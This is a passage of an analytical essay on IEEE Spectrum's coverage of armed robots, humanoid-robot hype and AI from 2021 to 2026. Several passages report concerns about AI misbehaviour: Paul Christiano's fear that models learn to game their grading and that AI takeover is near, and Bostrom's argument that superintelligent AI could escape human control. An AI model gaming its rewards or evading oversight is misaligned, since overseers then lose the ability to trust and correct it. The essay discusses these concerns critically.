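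Ackerman's doubt that a ban would work was better founded. He pointed out that companies were improving quadcopters for deliveries and that nobody was going to stop that research. Toby Walsh, who helped organize the letter, defended bans in The Conversation while answering a different critic, the philosopher Jai Galliott. Walsh noted that governments had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty against them, and that no army was using blinding lasers on a battlefield, although China and the United States had both developed them. His examples show that a ban can work without stopping everyone, but not that inspectors could enforce this one. A mine is easy to recognize, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software. Gubrud and the physicist Juergen Altmann had suggested that armies keep cryptographic proof that an accountable person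 controlled each weapon. This would answer much of Ackerman's objection if rival armies agreed to it.

The law professor Ian Kerr, who had signed the letter, called Ackerman a careful thinker in *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (Kerr, 2015). He agreed that no treaty would stop people from being able to build such robots, but didn't think this objection mattered. He wanted a ban because handing life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line", whoever does it. His argument doesn't depend on casualty numbers, so even if robots killed far fewer civilians, he would have to keep them off the battlefield and accept the additional deaths.

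Spectrum published both sides of the debate. The letter's authors replied to Ackerman in "Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons", and the roboticist Ronald Arkin answered them on 5 August, according to Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015). His guest post, IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, supported Ackerman on the main point. Arkin wrote that people have a dismal record in war and that robots without anger, fear or a need to protect themselves might do better. If so, he argued, there might be a moral duty to use them.

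But Arkin wanted much tighter limits than Ackerman had proposed. He said that recognizing targets and people who are out of the fight was a profound technical challenge, and he did not oppose a ban if the world wanted one. In an article that December, Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers had shown that the weapons could protect civilians better than soldiers do. After that, he would allow them only alongside soldiers on narrow missions such as clearing rooms, with a way for people to override them. Arkin's proposal is better because it requires evidence that the weapons can protect civilians before armies use them.

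Neither man dealt fully with what happens when autonomous weapons meet each other. Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, complained that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control" and imagined future systems outwitting one another too fast for people to follow. Gubrud's version of this danger doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Hostile teams design their systems in secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the weapons will react to each other. A false alarm on one side could set off real shooting before any officer had sorted it out. This risk is the best argument for a ban, since it exists even if every robot is more careful than a soldier.

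Gubrud and Arkin drew opposite lessons from the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Gubrud accepted that human error seemed to have been decisive, but also blamed excessive reliance on complex automated systems under time pressure. Arkin blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit what they see to what they already expect, and thought robots could avoid it. A learned system has a version of this problem, because its training examples determine how it classifies new input.

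The debate continued in Spectrum until at least 2018, when Paul Scharre, an architect of Directive 3000.09, discussed a campaign video about small killer drones in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. The Arms Control Association described more than eight years of inconclusive diplomatic talks in Geneva among 125 states, with Russia and the United States resisting binding rules. Those talks work by consensus, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of over 250 organizations, wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". There was still no binding treaty at the start of 2026.

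### Humanoid robots

Spectrum's recent articles on humanoid robots are much more critical of the industry than Ackerman was of the idea of armed robots. The main one is *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* (11 September 2025). An extract reposted on a blog doesn't list an author. Ackerman probably wrote the article, since he covers robots, but it is safer to treat it as evidence of the magazine's robotics coverage than of his personal views.

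The article called the market for humanoid robots "almost entirely hypothetical". Tesla aimed to build 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025 and at least ten times as many the next year, and the start-up Figure saw "a path to 100,000 robots" by 2029. Analysts at Bank of America predicted that 18,000 humanoids would ship worldwide in 2025, and those at Morgan Stanley expected more than a billion robots by 2050, in a market worth $5 trillion. Yet even the most successful companies had deployed only a handful, in carefully controlled pilot projects.

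Manufacturing was not the main obstacle. Companies around the world installed about 500,000 industrial robots in 2023. If a humanoid needs roughly the components of four industrial arms, as the article assumed, the same volume of parts would make 125,000 humanoids a year, well above Tesla's target for 2026.

The harder problem was demand. Melonee Wise, who had just left as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Spectrum she didn't think anyone had found a use for several thousand humanoids in one facility. Bringing in each new customer takes weeks or months, so a company can't easily grow by selling a few robots at a time. Most of the industry was betting instead on robots that could each do ten jobs. Many assumed that progress in AI would produce them, but the article said it was unclear "how, when, or if that will happen".

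Wise had been just as blunt while Agility still employed her, which makes her more credible. "We are in a major humanoid hype cycle," she told a trade show in 2025, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), and she complained that the industry was silent about safety. Engineers can usually make a factory arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.

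Bank of America's short-term forecast was more accurate than the article's tone suggested. The bank predicted 18,000 humanoid shipments in 2025, and Kiplinger's *Humanoid Robots Are About to be Put to the Test* cites a Counterpoint Research count of 16,000 installed that year, 11 percent fewer. The count doesn't show how many of them did useful work, so it doesn't refute Wise's point about demand.

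Reliability was still a problem the following spring, when Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked researchers behind two leading humanoids, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility's Digit, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. One answered "Not reliably," and the other didn't think the problem was "totally solved".

In April 2026 Spectrum interviewed Gill Pratt, who designed the robotics challenge that the US defense research agency DARPA announced in 2012. The headline, preserved in *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026), was "Gill Pratt Says Humanoid Robots' Moment Is Finally Here", which attributed the optimism to Pratt. In the introduction, Spectrum recalled the contest's "absolutely incredible moments" and its famous blooper video, and asked how to navigate "the humanoid hype bubble".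 Pratt, who now runs the Toyota Research Institute, said that robot bodies had long been capable and that AI had finally given them adequate brains. If he is right, the robots Spectrum now covers depend heavily on learned behavior, which Ackerman's 2012 account of programming described poorly.

Someone can expect robots to do most physical work eventually and still doubt that Tesla will sell 50,000 of them next year. Ackerman's standards of evidence are harder to reconcile. In the 2025 article, he looked for customers, working deployments and safe machines. In 2012 and 2015, he had accepted a list of sensors and a few rules as grounds for expecting armed robots to outdo soldiers, perhaps very soon, though a mistake by an armed robot does far more harm than one by a warehouse robot.

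He has shown no clear sign of changing his mind about weapons. The humanoid articles are about factories and warehouses, and someone could accept all their criticisms and still believe that armed robots will one day spare civilians.

The subjects of armed robots and robot hype are now converging. *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) opens with Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid that ran 100 meters in under nine seconds at a robot games in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's world record. By Brooks's distinction between performance and competence, the sprint is weak evidence that the robot could clear a building, where it would have to deal with stairs, doors and frightened civilians.

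## Eliza Strickland and the AI coverage of 2021 to 2026

The AI that Pratt credits with giving robots adequate brains grew out of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple artificial neurons on many examples. In October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, Spectrum published "The Great AI Reckoning", a special report on whether deep learning was reaching its limits. Eliza Strickland wrote the report's history of AI, *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its subtitle is a question about whether there is a way out of AI's "boom-and-bust cycle".

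### Booms, slumps and the limits of deep learning

Strickland began with the workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, for which John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Two rival camps emerged from that period. Symbolists wrote rules for machines to follow, while connectionists built networks that learned from data. Both camps promised too much. In 1958 The New York Times quoted the connectionist Frank Rosenblatt as saying that his machine, with 400 light sensors and about 1,000 artificial neurons, would be the first to think as the human brain does. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". Government funding soon began to shrink, and the first AI winter came in the 1970s.

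Strickland's explanation of the second AI winter differs from the one Hayes-Roth gave Horgan. He blamed the difficulty of adapting an AI program built for one task to another. Strickland wrote that the market for expert systems crashed because they needed specialized hardware, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. Both explanations may be right. Hardware costs explain why the market collapsed when it did, and the need to keep writing rules helps explain why expert systems did not recover once computers were cheap. Her example of that work was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a machine common sense. By 2017 its team had written 24.5 million rules, but Cyc was still nowhere near general intelligence.

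The connectionists benefited from cheap computers, a huge supply of training data from the web, and fast chips from the video-game industry. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won a contest in sorting photographs with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. The following year, almost every entrant used neural networks.

Strickland thought deep learning still had serious limits. Its systems were built for narrow purposes and could not apply an ability learned for one task to another, so she called it "laughable" to expect one of the US Army's road-clearing robots to make a cup of coffee. Learning a new task usually made a system forget the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The systems were also opaque and learned far less efficiently than a toddler.

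The cost of computing also worried many researchers. According to an OpenAI analysis Strickland cited, the computing power used to train the biggest systems had doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. At the newer rate, it grows roughly 130-fold in two years.

Developers have since overcome the first of these limits, at least for work done on a computer. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science. It concerns puzzles in which you set many yes-or-no switches so that a list of conditions holds. Trying every combination doubles the work with each extra switch, and the conjecture was that no method could avoid exponential growth in the hardest cases. A narrow system might produce one result in mathematics, so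 the range of office work in Epoch's tests is better evidence of breadth, even though the models fell short of Epoch's standard. The coffee-making robot is less certain, since humanoids still have trouble with stairs and doorways.

Engineers have mostly worked around forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, and training it on a second task can overwrite the values needed for the first. Developers now train a large model on many tasks together, and users supply new information in their requests, which leaves the model's stored numbers unchanged. The problem can return when someone retrains a finished model on new material.

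Computing is still expensive, but companies have been willing to pay for it. "Fixing AI's Zero Problem", which Spectrum ran in June 2026, returned to the problem by describing hardware for sparse computing. Many of the numbers in a neural network are zero or close to it, and a chip that skips them can do the same job with less work and energy.

Strickland also described a way to address opacity, using hybrid systems that relied on neural networks for perception and hand-written symbols for reasoning, so that users could follow how the system reached its conclusion. In the same issue, Ackerman reported that the Army was looking at such hybrids because it distrusted systems it could not inspect. He had reassured readers in 2012 that engineers could simply correct a robot's program, but by 2021 he was reporting the Army's doubts that it could understand what its robots had learned.

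On the subtitle's question, Strickland allowed that another AI winter was possible but concluded that "there's scant evidence that there's a fizzle in our future". Companies were already making money from AI, she wrote, and would never go back. Her judgment was right and holds up much better than Horgan's, published ten months earlier. But she did not foresee that large language models would drive the next boom. Her history doesn't mention them, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020.

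### The scorecard of June 2023

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That month many AI experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments" for six months, and at the end of May an overlapping group signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In June, a month after Zorpette's interview with Brooks, Spectrum published "The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard". Strickland and Zorpette probably compiled it, but the introduction presents the judgments as IEEE Spectrum's, so they are better evidence of the magazine's outlook than of either editor's.

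The scorecard covered the views of 22 "AI luminaries" on whether the success of large language models pointed toward AGI and whether AGI would be catastrophic for civilization. The editors searched news articles, social media and books for public statements instead of asking the experts directly. They then used their "best judgment" to summarize each person's beliefs and assign a yes, no or maybe on each question. They invited anyone they had misrepresented to complain, and promised to fix mistakes.

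The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI* counted eight of the 22 who thought language models could lead to AGI and four who thought AGI could bring catastrophe. The introduction named the people at the extremes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, while Brooks thought we were no closer to it than 30 years before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued long before GPT-4 that an AGI far smarter than people would probably escape human control and destroy civilization. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejected such scenarios.

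The two totals don't show how many of the 22 experts believed both that language models would lead to AGI and that AGI would be catastrophic. The number could be anywhere from zero to four, and finding it requires reading the table person by person. At least ten experts didn't get a yes on either question, so most of the doubt about catastrophe may have been doubt about GPT-4.

A yes, no or maybe also hides how likely someone thinks a disaster is. If one researcher puts the chance at 5 percent and another at 45, both might be counted as a no because neither thinks a disaster is probable, although the second estimate is nine times the first. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives 5 percent as the low end of AI-safety researcher David Dalrymple's estimate, and points out that even a one-in-20 chance of extinction could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

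The choice of experts matters as much as the wording. People become luminaries partly by making striking public statements, so a list of them will probably contain a larger share of firm believers and firm skeptics than the field does. Surveys of ordinary researchers avoid this problem but have others. One survey of 2,778 researchers led to headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey was biased toward alarm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes another survey, in which the biggest worry for only 3 percent of researchers was out-of-control AI threatening human existence.

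These results conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The scorecard instead measured what well-known people had been saying in public, so it is a poor estimate of the risk, though it describes the debate of 2023 well.

One passage in the introduction reads like a verdict. It described researchers between the extremes who feared that AI would disrupt employment, worsen bias and produce propaganda on a massive scale, and continued: "Worrisome? Yes, extremely so. Apocalyptic? No." Judging by its position, this summarizes what those researchers believed. But the editors wrote it in their own voice, without attribution, so readers could reasonably take it as the magazine's opinion. Either way it settles little, since everyone on the list already agreed that job losses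 and propaganda fall short of an apocalypse, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried about something different.

By November 2026 the experts' disagreement fitted the scorecard's categories even less well. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He would probably count as a yes on both of the scorecard's questions.

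Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a very different view that month in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on its capabilities. They have a definite position, but under the 2023 rules they might get two maybes, the same as someone who had not thought about the matter.

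Brooks and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether GPT-4 was a step toward AGI. Christiano agrees with Kapoor's group that AI is powerful and improving, but they disagree about how much time there is to prepare. Kapoor's group recommends institutional reform and calls society's resilience the most neglected defense. Both take years, so the advice is much less useful if Christiano is right about the next three years.

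### Alignment, safety grades and slop

Strickland's speaker biography for the SXSW festival in March 2024 lists AI ethics, alignment and the technology's effects on society as subjects of "particular interest" to her. That interest doesn't show what she thinks about them, and her published work on alignment is mostly reporting.

In 2023 Strickland interviewed Jan Leike, who was then leading OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Spectrum's headline was "OpenAI's Moonshot: Solving the AI Alignment Problem". An AI-generated summary in *OpenAI's Moonshot* (Abulafia, 2023) said the article was about OpenAI's attempt to create AGI, which fairly describes the company's ambition but misses the subject of the interview.

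In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode recorded at about the same time, Leike describes the plan. The team wanted to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years, by mid-2027. It would first build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then use that system to solve the rest of the problem.

The obvious difficulty with the plan is that you need to trust the automated researcher before anyone has solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. The plan can still work if people find alignment research much easier to check than to produce, as they do with many mathematical proofs. Nobody knows whether alignment research is like that. A flaw that shows up only once a system is smarter than its checkers would be very hard to catch beforehand.

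OpenAI disbanded the team before it could find out. Leike left in May 2024, accusing OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. According to TIME's *Jan Leike*, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had dedicated 20 percent of its computing power to the problem.

"Moonshot" suited the project in one respect, because the target was ambitious and had a deadline. The automated researcher may even arrive on time if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but the solution looks much further off. Transformer concluded that parts of alignment were proving easier than feared, but that the hardest problem remained untouched because developers are still working with models that aren't really superhuman.

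Strickland also covered AI companies' safety grades in "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety", which Spectrum ran on 13 December 2024 with a subtitle giving the grades as mostly Ds and Fs. The date and wording come from the page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), which graded the companies. Its panel of academics and other specialists included Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and hosted the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons that Ackerman had opposed. Its campaigning doesn't make the grades wrong, but the institute chose both the questions and the panel.

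The best companies' grades had improved somewhat by July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. A company can therefore earn a respectable grade for many smaller measures even after abandoning the commitment that would matter most in an emergency.

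The magazine's more recent work on AI harm has been about trust in published knowledge. Benjamin Skuse, a freelance writer with a doctorate in applied mathematics, tried to get papers written by AI past the IEEE's defenses. In the November editor's note, *Guarding the Gates of Knowledge*, Goldstein (2026) quotes Strickland, the magazine's "features and AI beat editor," on the experiment. For one paper, she said, Skuse "basically hit 'run experiment' and 'write paper'" and submitted the result untouched.

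Goldstein reported that the IEEE's human reviewers and checking software were keeping pace for now. But Skuse's test was against people using free tools, and Goldstein acknowledged that more advanced models no longer make the same mistakes. The result is therefore reassuring only about crude forgeries. The IEEE deserves some credit for letting its magazine report on an attempt to fool its journals.

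Strickland came closer to a personal opinion here than in her reporting on alignment. She imagined AI systems writing papers for other AI systems to read and said, "We'll just get left out of the loop." Goldstein was more practical. His advice was "Trust but verify," and he wrote that Claude and Gemini often do useful work for him but that he still can't trust their answers.

### The 2025 review and the AI Index

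In her review of Spectrum's AI coverage in 2025, Strickland described its aim as "separating signal from noise". She named contributors who do different kinds of writing. Matthew S. Smith, a contributing editor, writes about AI and consumer technology, and Matthew Hutson is a science journalist. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write opinion essays.

The 2023 scorecard had asked about AGI without a test for recognizing it, a weakness Hutson addressed in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It*. He described a panel on which one speaker said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. The two may have been judging the same systems by different definitions. Hutson concluded that in most cases the term should come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark".

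Schneier and Sanders argued for more hope about AI in a 2025 Spectrum essay, reposted on Schneier on Security as *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*. They began with its harms, including AI-generated slop, deepfakes, deadlier warfare, exploited data workers and enormous demands for energy. But they feared that scientists who saw AI as a lost cause would stop trying to influence it, and they pointed to beneficial uses such as translating neglected languages and predicting protein structures. They wanted scientists to push for an ethical industry, document harmful uses, put AI to good use themselves and prepare universities and other institutions for its effects.

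The essay compares two surveys to show how gloomy scientists had become. In a Pew study, 56 percent of AI experts predicted that AI would have positive effects on society. In a 2023 survey of 232 scientists, those more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life outnumbered the others by nearly three to one. The surveys asked different questions two years apart, which weakens the comparison. The essay's main argument, that even justified pessimism can do damage if it keeps capable people from acting, doesn't depend on it.

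Some of the AI hype in Spectrum comes from advertisers. Three days before Goldstein's column on trust, the magazine carried a sponsored article from the chip maker Qualcomm, headlined "Consumer Appetite for Personal AI Goes Mainstream". It relied on a survey commissioned by Qualcomm, which found, among other things, that people were keener on AI devices when they heard that Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips were inside. The article was labeled as Qualcomm's, so it isn't evidence of what the editors believe. Readers who want Spectrum's own judgment on AI hype therefore have to check who wrote each article.

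Spectrum also tries to sort what matters in AI from what doesn't by regularly publishing a selection of graphs from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report. Strickland wrote the 2025 selection, whose 12 graphs included both good news, such as the falling price of using AI, and bad news, such as the carbon emissions from training it.

The June 2026 print issue had another 12. IEEE (2026) lists no author for that selection, so it is safer to credit it to the magazine than to Strickland. It described investment as "skyrocketing" while AI's effects on jobs and public perception remained mixed. The format had hardly changed in a year, and the magazine still set the industry's growth beside doubts about its results.

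Graphs like these are a good check on hype, because if a company transforms the economy as it promises, the effects should eventually appear in figures for adoption, revenue and employment. They are much less useful for judging a warning like Christiano's, because yearly statistics describe what has already happened. A rise in investment is equally consistent with people keeping control of the technology and with their being about to lose it.
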